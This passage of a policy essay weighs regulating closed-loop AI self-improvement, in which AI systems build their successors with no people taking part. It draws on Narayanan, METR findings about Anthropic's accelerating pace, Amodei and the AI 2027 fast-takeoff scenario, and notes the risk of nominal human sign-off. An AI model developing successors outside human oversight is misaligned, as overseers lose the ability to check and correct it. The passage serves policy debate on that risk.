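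In September 2026, Narayanan suggested that closed-loop self-improvement, in which people take no part, would be a better target for regulation than computing thresholds. METR's findings give some support to this suggestion, because a regulator who tracked only the size of training runs could have missed the acceleration at Anthropic.

This brings Narayanan closer to people he usually disagrees with. He and Kapoor have argued that AI's risks arise mainly when people deploy it, but a rule about closed loops would apply inside the laboratory, before a model had any customers. Amodei makes a similar distinction between using AI to help with development and letting it build its successor alone. Such a rule should also do well in the break-even calculation. If Narayanan is right that the important obstacles lie outside the laboratory, society would lose little by forbidding closed loops in a slow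 takeoff. If *AI 2027* is right, the rule would interrupt the most dangerous process it describes.

The two camps could still disagree about when to act. People still take part in Anthropic's most important work, so a ban on fully closed loops might change nothing the company does now, even though its pace has roughly doubled. Someone who expects a fast takeoff would want the rule to apply earlier, while people still do some of the work. Narayanan could reply that this would restrict useful research tools because of a danger that may never arrive.

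They would also have to define what counts as a person taking part. Otherwise, a company could technically comply by employing one person to approve every decision without checking it. The law would have to specify what people must understand before they approve a new model, and give them enough time and authority to refuse.
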